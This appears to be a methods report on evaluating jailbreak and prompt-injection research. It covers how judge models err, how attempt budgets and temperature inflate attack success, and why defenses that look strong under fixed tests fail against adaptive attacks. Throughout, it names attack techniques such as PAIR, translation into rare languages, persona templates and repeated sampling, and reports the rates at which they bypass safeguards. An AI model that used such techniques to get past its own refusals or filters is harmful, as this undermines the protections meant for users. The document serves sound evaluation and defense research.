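Measuring a judge's error rates requires answers that people have labeled. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 such answers from HarmBench, taking the majority verdict of three people as correct. It compared HarmBench's own trained classifier with three small open-weight language models prompted to act as judges. The last column gives the ASR that each judge would have produced on this set, calculated from the published precision and recall. Precision is the share of answers the judge counts as successful attacks that really are successful.

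| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier missed few real successes but counted about 16% of the failures as successes. The language models instead counted real successes as failures, and two of them did so for more than four-fifths of the real successes. Replacing the classifier with Qwen2.5-7B would lower the measured success rate from 53% to 8% on the same answers.

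This is not a fair test of language-model judges in general. The three models were much weaker than the commercial models that many papers use, and Gao didn't tune the three models' instructions. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers had assembled these answers to validate it.

Gao then added harmless text to answers that the judges had correctly passed. Adding a single refusal sentence before the answer changed between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts, but hardly affected the classifier's. If a new target model tends to apologize before it helps, a weak language-model judge could therefore make it look safer than it is.

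Huang and colleagues compared eight published scoring methods on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. They had first removed every answer with a stock refusal phrase, which left only the harder cases. They counted an answer as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely, and 73 of the answers (22%) qualified. The table names each method after the attack or benchmark that used it, and the last column is again calculated from the published figures.

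| Scoring method | Kind of judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar* | prompted language model | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |
| PastTense | prompted language model | 39.9% | 75.3% | 42% |
| ADC | HarmBench classifier | 53.5% | 84.9% | 35% |
| CodeAttack | prompted language model | 46.1% | 72.6% | 35% |
| HarmBench | prompted language model | 52.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
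| StrongREJECT | graded rubric | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| I-FSJ | phrase rule, then classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DAN | prompted language model | 0% | 0% | unclear |

The text of the paper gives *JailbreakRadar*'s precision as 29.09%, but in the table that figure is its accuracy and the precision is 23.61%.

The same 330 answers could therefore yield a success rate anywhere from 0% to 92%. Most of this range comes from differences in instructions and scoring procedures rather than the underlying model, since six of the eight methods used GPT-4o mini as the judge. For example, *JailbreakRadar*'s method passed almost any answer that sounded willing, whether or not it provided the requested content.

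Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, also runs on GPT-4o mini. It breaks an answer into pieces, keeps only those relevant to the original request, and judges them. It was 97% accurate, but the comparison favors it because the people who labeled the answers used the definition of success that JailMeter was built around, while some of the other methods were designed to measure something else.

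### Why an old correction may fail on a new model

If researchers know a judge's recall and false-positive rate, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the example judge, an observed 11.7% becomes (0.117 − 0.10) ÷ 0.87, or about 2%. This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. If its false-positive rate on a new model's answers were 0.05 instead of 0.10, a true 2% would be observed as 6.8%, and the old correction would turn it into about −4%, which is impossible. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.15, the old correction would give about 8% for the same true 2%.

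Gao recommends a simpler correction for classifiers that pass too many answers: multiply the reported rate by the classifier's precision. On the 596 answers, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But precision depends on the share of answers that are real successes, as the 87% and 17% in the earlier table show. If the same classifier scored a model with a true rate of 2%, it would report about 18%, and multiplying by the old precision would only lower that to 15%.

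The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of about 0.16 on Gao's answers, compared with 0.85 and about 0.21 on Huang and colleagues'. Some of the difference may come from the stricter definition of success in the second test. A researcher who uses a judge's published error rates also adopts the definition of success used to measure them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines how judge accuracy varies with the target model and the attack, using 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges they tested did only slightly better than chance. For requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

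These figures are much worse than the classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's test, mainly because people labeled only answers that another judge had already passed. This left out the obvious refusals that every judge gets right. The figures therefore measure how judges handle difficult answers and can't be used as overall error rates. They do suggest that a judge's errors depend on the combination of model and attack, which is why a correction based on an old model can fail on its successor.

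A new model's writing style alone might change a judge's accuracy. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to answers that left the harmful content intact raised a judge's false-negative rate (the share of harmful answers it missed) by as much as 0.24. Companies often change how their models format answers and word warnings, so a judge validated on an older model's style may miss more harmful answers from a newer one.

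### When the judge changes the ranking

The order of results is reliable only if the judge's errors are similar for everything being compared, but researchers sometimes trust it even when they accept that exact success rates depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rate is 60% for one system, where the judge's mistakes are mostly false positives, and 46% for the other, where they are mostly false negatives.

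The largest reversal comes from Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each, then scored the results with a phrase rule, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the averages for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Phrase rule | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
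| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource-language attack puts the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric. The team read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. Those answers contained no refusal phrase, so the rule passed them. The classifier passed 40 of the 50, but at most 19 could have been real successes, so at least 21 of its passes were wrong.

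The rubric's low score for this attack is therefore believable, but its other scores are less certain. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts in this setting against human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts for PAP, which ranked first under the rubric with a 100% success rate on Vicuna. Some of the gap between judges may also exist because several attacks produced more than one answer per request, and the three procedures chose among them differently.

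Changing the judge can also reverse which of two target models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With an OpenAI language model as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The rule-based judge was stricter than the language model for Haiku but more lenient for Sonnet, so no single adjustment could reconcile the two results.

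In other comparisons, changing the judge disrupted rankings much less. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) ranked 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o mini. The rates differed, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. With 79 models that vary widely in safety, a judge can make many errors and still get the broad order right. In Zhang's test of judge instructions, DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of six models under every wording, while models in the middle often swapped places.

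Judges also agree more when they have less to interpret. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognize physical risks, gave its judges reference answers and fixed criteria for each field. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash changed no model's score by more than 1.5 percentage points. Only models with scores within 1.9 points of each other changed places in the ranking. A jailbreak judge usually has no reference answer, partly because writing one would mean producing the harmful content.

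Close rankings can change even when the judge stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran fixed versions of several judges ten times on the same general-purpose, non-jailbreak comparisons. With Gemini as the judge, the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B reversed in four of the ten runs. Researchers need to know how much a judge's results vary between runs before attributing a small difference to a change of judge.

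### When the judge is retired

Many groups use a commercial model as the judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces 30 published attacks and reports that GPT-4o was the most common automated judge among the 2025 papers in its set. GPT-4o is due to shut down in January 2027, on the same day as GPT-4o mini, which judged the answers for most of the methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

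When the original judge is no longer available, researchers may still be able to run the attack on an open-weight target and collect new answers, but they can't get that judge's verdicts on them. Some attacks also use the judge's scores to decide which prompt to try next, so a replacement judge could lead the search to different prompts and answers.

A replacement judge also has to be validated again. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier accuracy checks on StrongREJECT don't automatically apply when another model follows the same rubric. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions for judging a set of defended models. For the largest model, GPT-4o rated 90.8% of answers safe and Claude rated 95.3% safe. The unsafe share, which a jailbreak paper would report, falls by nearly half, from 9.2% to 4.7%, even though the safety scores are close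 and the paper calls the two judges strongly consistent.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the developers of JailbreakBench compared candidate judges on 200 jailbreak prompts and responses. GPT-4 and the open-weight model Llama-3-70B performed about equally well, but the developers chose Llama because GPT-4 was expensive and its provider could change it. An open-weight judge can become outdated as models' answers change, but researchers can still run it to measure how far its verdicts have drifted from human ones.

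### Scoring saved answers with both judges

Researchers can connect results from an old judge and a new one by having both score the same saved answers. Because the answers are identical, any difference in the success rate comes from the judging. Suppose that in the invented experiment, a hosted model rather than a keyword rule had passed 58 of the 100 answers from the March snapshot. A second group later tests the September snapshot with a new judge and gets 12. If both groups saved their answers, both judges can score both sets:

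| Answers from | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March snapshot | 58 | 40 |
| September snapshot | 35 | 12 |

Comparing the published figures gives a drop of 46 points. Scoring both sets of answers with the same judge gives a much smaller drop, 23 points with the old judge and 28 with the new one. The rest comes from the change of judge. The two estimates of the target's improvement differ because the judges disagree more about the September answers than about the March ones.

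After the old judge, GPT-4o, shuts down, nobody can obtain the 35. If the first group saved its answers, the second group can still make a fair comparison under the new judge, between 40 and 12. Scoring the newer answers with GPT-4o before January would show whether the old judge gives a similar result.

If an older paper's answers are lost, researchers can only estimate what the new judge would have made of them. Suppose the new judge passes 39 of the 58 March answers that the old judge passed, and one of the 42 that it failed. For a lost set of answers with an old ASR of 30%, the estimate is:

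new ASR ≈ (39 ÷ 58) × 30% + (1 ÷ 42) × 70% ≈ 22%

The gap between judges usually depends on the success rate, so a fixed adjustment, such as subtracting the 18-point gap from the March test to get 12%, is unreliable. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini as judges of jailbreak answers. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, success rates were 12.3 points lower on average for undefended models, but at most 2 points lower where a strong defense had brought the rate close to zero.

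The formula allows for different success rates, but it still assumes that the lost answers were similar to the saved ones, which is risky if the two sets came from different models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two judges score the same 3,534 answers to medical questions for unsafe overconfidence. One judge's unsafe rate was 54 percentage points higher than the other's for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. A conversion based on Grok's answers would not have worked for Gemini's. Researchers should therefore base the conversion on saved answers from each model and attack they want to compare.

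It also needs enough answers. With 100 answers and the split above, the 18-point gap has a 95% interval of about 10 to 26 points. Four hundred answers would halve the margin of error.

Two judges with similar totals may not be interchangeable, because they can disagree about individual answers. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark that uses images and text, the average success rate on one set of requests was 21.4% with GPT-5 nano as the judge and 23.3% with Qwen3-235B, but the two judges agreed on a success in only 13.8% of cases. Publishing only the averages would hide this disagreement, and the judges might be much further apart on the next model. Researchers therefore need to save the verdict on each answer as well as the total.

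Rescoring can translate a result from one judge to another, but it can't show which judge is right. To find that out, people have to label a sample of the answers. Labeling only the answers the judges disagree about would miss their shared mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

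## Attempt counts and sampling settings

Two groups can attack the same snapshot, use the same judge and still report very different success rates because one of them allowed more tries. Papers also combine tries in several ways. If each try on a request has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, the expected rates are:

| Measure | A request counts as a success if | Expected rate |
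|---|---|---|
| One-try success | the only try works | p |
| Any-of-k success | at least one of k tries works | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| Consistent success | all k tries work | p^k |

The any-of-k formula gives the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so if the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

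Suppose a company updates its model and halves an attack's chance per try from 5% to 2.5%.

| Tries allowed | ASR before | ASR after | Share of the ASR lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92% | 7% |

A paper that allows one try would correctly report that the update halved the success rate, while a paper that allows 100 would correctly report a change that looks negligible. The attacker needs about twice as many tries after the update, since 100 tries now achieve what 50 did before.

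Small changes in the success rate per try can barely affect any-of-k success but greatly affect consistent success, which requires every try to work. If an update lowers an attack's chance of success per try from 90% to 80%, the any-of-10 rate stays at practically 100%, but the share of requests on which all ten tries work falls from 35% to 11%.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that all requests are equally easy, and they rarely are. In the invented experiment, the group ran five tries on each request, and 40% of the answers passed. With p = 40%, the formula gives an any-of-five rate of 92%, but the group counted only 62%. Some requests succeeded on most tries and others never did, so many of the extra tries went to requests that had already succeeded or never would.

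Published figures show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the arithmetic is the same. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten tries, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's figures for the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting without safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would pass 99% by the 24th.

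Estimating a separate chance for each request instead tends to make the predicted ASR too low. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested three attacks on two models with 159 HarmBench requests. They measured each request's success rate over 100 tries and used the formula to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries. The predictions missed by 12 percentage points on average, and none was too high. A request with a true success chance of 0.5% per try has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries. The formula then predicts that it will never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

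Feng and colleagues got the average error down to 1.7 points by fitting a curve to how the chances vary across requests. With many tries, the share of requests that still resist then shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

share resisting at N tries ≈ share resisting at n tries × (n ÷ N)^α

A larger α means extra tries help the attacker more. Because α differs between attacks, their ranking can change with the number of tries allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters in a prompt did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM with one try, but had overtaken it by the 15th. At 1,000 tries, it led 93% to 75%. Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks swap places when they changed the number of attempts allowed.

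The value of extra tries also depends on what changes between them. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates new variations of a prompt from repeated answers to the same variation. If a variation happens to be a bad one, all the answers to it are likely to fail. A hundred answers to one variation are therefore less useful to an attacker than one answer to each of a hundred variations, though a paper could report either as "100 tries". Biroli also disputes the power law, finding that the exponent drifts as tries increase. This makes predictions far beyond the measured range uncertain. However, Biroli's evidence comes from five small open-weight models, mostly with noise added inside the model instead of changes to the text.

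None of this applies to attacks that learn from the target's answers, such as PAIR. Their chance of success changes from try to try, so the only reliable way to find their success rate at 20 tries is to run all 20.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature can greatly increase any-of-k success while having little effect on one-try success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, with 49 tries per request under each. The one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost no chance before. A request whose success rate rises from 0% to 3% barely changes the overall one-try rate, but it has a 78% chance of succeeding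 at least once in 49 tries.

With enough tries, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests up to 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, Llama 2 gave at least one answer that passed the judge for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in *JailbreakRadar* had a reported success rate of 88% on this model, and most others were below 60%. The judges differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a paper that reports success in any of 50 attempts should show that its attack does better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

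Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, and none succeeded with one try. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% under the phrase rule and 50% under the StrongREJECT rubric. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it would produce a 63% success rate after 100 tries even if no answer was harmful. Some of the 50% could therefore be judge error.

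Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance alone changes a verdict. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. At temperature 1.0, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict about 90% of the time. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, so verdicts on more dangerous topics probably change less often.

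Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. At that setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests still got different verdicts with different seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent. The remaining variation can be larger on commercial models. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero and found that Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

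Newer models increasingly drop support for old sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, or top-p and top-k, which limit the model to its more probable words, and that it ignores these settings if they are sent. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. A harness could therefore keep sending "temperature 0" from an old configuration file, get no error, and record a setting that the model never used.

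### Requiring ten successes in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm became interested in consistency after finding that a jailbreak prompt could work on only five of ten attempts even though the attack's reported attack success rate (ASR) was 80%. They tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of a prompt, on five open-weight models. They used two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

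An attack normally keeps a prompt as soon as one answer passes the judge. The team instead required up to ten successes in a row during the search, each on a new answer. Separately, it required the finished prompt to receive up to ten harmful verdicts in a row in the final test.

| Change | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Final test requires 10 harmful verdicts instead of 1 | falls 12 to 24 points |
| Search requires 10 successes in a row instead of 1 | rises 12 to 30 points in the ten-verdict test |
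| Judge's temperature during the search varies from 0 to 1 | shifts 20 to 30 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge, at most 8 elsewhere |
| Judge's temperature in the final test rises from 0 to 1 | falls 15 to 54 points |

PAIR, for example, fell from 96% with one verdict to 80% with ten. The judge caused the drop, since requiring ten verdicts made no difference when the team set the judge's temperature to zero in the final test. The 12-to-24-point drop therefore shows how often a randomly varying judge changes its verdict, and is little evidence of how often the target would help again.

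The paper has two inconsistencies that affect how far to trust these sizes. According to its introduction, a higher judge temperature in the final test inflates the one-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but the results section reports a fall of 54 points, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule. A fall makes more sense under that rule, since each extra verdict is another chance for the judge to reject the answer. The results section also mentions a set of ten requests, while the appendix calculates margins of error for 1,000. If ten is correct, five runs of each would make 50 per setting, and a 12-point change would amount to six runs.

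### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. To check these conditions, researchers first have to define the quantity each ASR estimates. The definition covers what counts as harmful help, which requests the result is meant to represent, and what the attacker may do, including how many tries are allowed.

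Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of quantities that aren't comparable is a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same model. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings and counted as successful if the best of the 392 was judged a jailbreak, while GCG drew only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

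Papers can also use the same name for different metrics. *JailbreakRadar* uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant works, while the paper that introduced GPTFuzz uses it for the success rate of the best single template. For the two wordings in the invented experiment, the *JailbreakRadar* definition gives 49% and the GPTFuzz definition gives 40%.

The same problem arises when the papers are a year apart. Suppose an old paper reports a 62% success rate for the role-play template on the March snapshot, with up to five tries per request, and a new one reports 12% on the September snapshot with one try. The requests and judge are the same. The apparent drop is 50 points, but the March rate with one try was 40%, so 22 of those points come from allowing fewer tries.

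If the old paper gave only its five-try rate, readers couldn't make that correction. The September rate over five independent tries could be anywhere from 12%, if the same requests succeed every time, to 47%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed. The drop in the five-try rate would then be between 15 and 50 points.

Measurements can also lose validity over time. *JailbreakRadar* took its request categories from companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the paper's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. OpenAI has changed that policy several times since, so an older paper and a newer one could both define harm as "what OpenAI forbids" and mean different things.

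Repeating the old procedure exactly doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that no longer measures the same ability because developers included it in a new model's training data. The same can happen with published jailbreak prompts. Tests can also differ and still be comparable. PAIR generates different prompts for each snapshot, but the results estimate the same kind of quantity if the attacker model, budget and goal are the same.

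A security team that has to choose a model or filter now, with whatever numbers exist, could argue that rough comparisons are usually good enough, and some evidence supports this. Monteuuis and colleagues found that PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, however many verdicts they required. No plausible change of procedure explains AIM's fall from 96% to zero on GPT-3.5. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their critique to tests that only aim to show that a weakness exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the critique is qualitative and doesn't measure the size of the gap in evidence.

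Rough comparisons are most useful when the known differences work against the conclusion. More tries can't lower an any-of-k rate, so if a new paper allowed five tries and still reported a lower rate than an old paper that allowed one, the budget didn't cause the drop. If the new paper allowed fewer tries, the budget could have caused the entire drop. Feng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks can swap ranks, so even the order of two attacks isn't reliable when budgets differ. Zero successes can also mislead, because zero in 100 single tries is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would give 95% with 100 tries if every request were equally easy.

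### Settings that separate decay from a changed procedure

Each of these settings can change in a way that makes a later model look safer than it is:

| Setting to record | Change that could pass for a safer model |
|---|---|
| Tries per request, and when the attack stops | the later test allows fewer tries |
| How tries combine into a success | all of ten must work, instead of any of ten |
| Number of prompt variations, and answers to each | 100 answers to one variation replace one answer to each of 100 |
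| Target's sampling settings, and whether the endpoint used them | less random answers give unlikely successes fewer chances |
| Judge's temperature, and verdicts per answer | ten matching verdicts replace one |
| Requests used to develop the attack | new requests replace the ones the prompts were tuned on |

The most useful record is the verdict on every try, in order, because later researchers can use it to recalculate the success rate for a smaller budget. If a request had c successes in n independent tries, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is:

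1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. Feng and colleagues cite this formula from tests of code-writing models. If a request succeeded in two of ten tries, it has a 78% chance of at least one success in five tries. Averaging these chances over all requests makes an old ten-try result comparable with a new five-try test. For an attack that learns from earlier answers, researchers should instead check whether it had succeeded by its fifth try. Researchers can't calculate results for more tries than a paper recorded, so they can't convert an old one-try result into a five-try result.

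## Why measured defense gains shrink

A defense may later reduce attack success by less than its paper reported, even if the defense itself hasn't changed. Attackers may find stronger attacks that succeed more often against the defended model. A new model may refuse more attacks on its own, which leaves fewer for the defense to block. Or someone may apply the defense to a model that responds to it differently from the one its developers used.

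### Less to gain on a safer model

Suppose a filter cuts the ASR on an older model from 60% to 10%, a gain of 50 percentage points. On a newer model with no filter, the same attack succeeds on only 8% of requests, slightly less often than on the older model with the filter. Adding the filter to the newer model can therefore gain at most 8 points. If the filter works as well as before, stopping five-sixths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the ASR falls from 8% to about 1.3%, a gain of less than 7 points.

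The smaller gain is much harder to measure. These intervals assume two independent samples, with 100 requests using the defense and 100 without it.

| Successes without and with the defense | Measured gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 | 50 points | 38 to 60 points |
| 8 and 1 | 7 points | 1 to 14 points |
| 8 and 4 | 4 points | −3 to 11 points |

In the last row, the defense may have halved the success rate or done nothing. A group would need about 550 requests in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, but fewer than 20 for a fall from 60% to 10%. When success rates are as low as 4% or 8%, a judge's mistakes can also outnumber the real successes.

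Reporting the proportional cut avoids the ceiling, since the filter removes five-sixths of the successes on both models, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. With only 8 successes without the defense, one extra success under it lowers the cut from 88% to 75%.

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) reports an extreme case of the ceiling. An attack that disguises requests in code worked on 77% of prompts against the smallest Llama 2 model, and two of the three defenses tested cut that to zero. The attack worked on only 1% of prompts against the largest Llama 2 model, so the same defenses could lower the rate by at most one percentage point.

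### Old prompts flatter a defense

An outdated set of test prompts limits the measurable gain in the same way. If the model already refuses the prompts without the defense, a near-zero attack success rate with it is no evidence that the defense did anything.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) encountered this problem when choosing a benchmark for *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. On their undefended models, AdvBench prompts succeeded 0.7% of the time and JailbreakBench prompts 2.2%. They dropped both and used HarmBench, where the undefended rates were 34.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. If they had kept the older sets, even a defense that did nothing would have shown an attack success rate below 3%.

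The problem also affects research on prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard fixed injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense added to that model started with a near-perfect score.

Some old jailbreaks now succeed less often than plain requests. Luo and Han tried AIM and two other persona templates five times per request. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none of the three succeeded on more than 1% of requests, while plain requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. The gap was far larger on GPT-3.5, where AIM succeeded on 2% and plain requests on 46%. The template itself probably triggers the refusal. A group that tested a filter on GPT-3.5 with AIM would report an attack success rate of 2% or less, even though an attacker could get almost half of the requests answered without a template.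 Luo and Han left persona templates out of their defense tests for this reason.

Old prompts make the defended rate look better but the gain look smaller, so readers need the undefended rate for the same prompts to interpret either one. If a filter or model was trained on published jailbreaks and the test prompts come from the same collections, a good score may only mean that the defense recognizes prompts from its training data.

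### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ten of the 12.

The team used four kinds of attacker: a search that uses the model's internals, a language model trained by trial and error, a language model that repeatedly improves a pool of candidate prompts, and people. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

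| Type of defense | Results of the automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Added wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check the attacker isn't told about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

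Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate on a standard set of fixed injections, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The 95% rate against MELON is for an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works, and the rate without that knowledge was 76%.

People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On a subset where the team compared the two directly, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

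These results are strong evidence that static tests overstate protection, but only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defenses. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection. The rates also can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks differed.

A second group reached a similar conclusion on a smaller model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defenses with the best static scores on Qwen3-4B, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had success rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack.

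An adaptive result can also go out of date, because "adaptive" covers attackers of very different strength. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard blocked every fixed injection. Their adaptive attack succeeded 4.6% of the time when PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.0% when it protected GPT-4o mini, while Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues' attacker had six rounds to improve an injection and learned only whether it had worked, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attacker also saw the filter's confidence score.

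Most of the defenses that held up in Ma and colleagues' tests limit what the system may do instead of trying to recognize an attack. Such limits suit an assistant that makes payments or sends messages, but they are harder to apply against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself.

### Higher success rates can hide a larger gain

A stronger attack succeeds more often against the bare model as well as the defended one, so a higher success rate against the defended model doesn't necessarily mean that the defense now achieves less. Many reports of broken defenses leave out the comparison with the bare model.

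Bayoumi and colleagues ran both comparisons on 300 HarmBench requests. The static test used one fixed prompt per request, while the adaptive test gave a second language model up to ten tries. The self-reminder defense adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests, and spotlighting marks the user's text as data to handle with care. The layered defense combines the two and has the model review its own answer before releasing it.

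| Target and defense | Static test | Gain | Adaptive test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layered | 34.0% to 9.7% | 24.3 points | 74.3% to 45.0% | 29.3 points |
| Llama, layered | 21.7% to 4.0% | 17.7 points | 47.7% to 11.7% | 36.0 points |
| Llama, self-reminder | 21.7% to 8.0% | 13.7 points | 47.7% to 16.3% | 31.4 points |
| Llama, spotlighting | 21.7% to 7.0% | 14.7 points | 47.7% to 31.3% | 16.4 points |

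On Qwen, the attack success rate with the defense in place rose from 9.7% under the static attack to 45.0% under the adaptive one. The defense prevented more successes under the adaptive attack than under the static one, but the share of would-be successes it prevented fell from 71% to 39%. A paper could accurately report either the higher number or the lower share, depending on its argument.

The two simple defenses, spotlighting and the self-reminder, were indistinguishable on Llama in the static test, but spotlighting failed about twice as often under the adaptive attack. Anyone choosing between them by static scores could easily have picked the weaker one.

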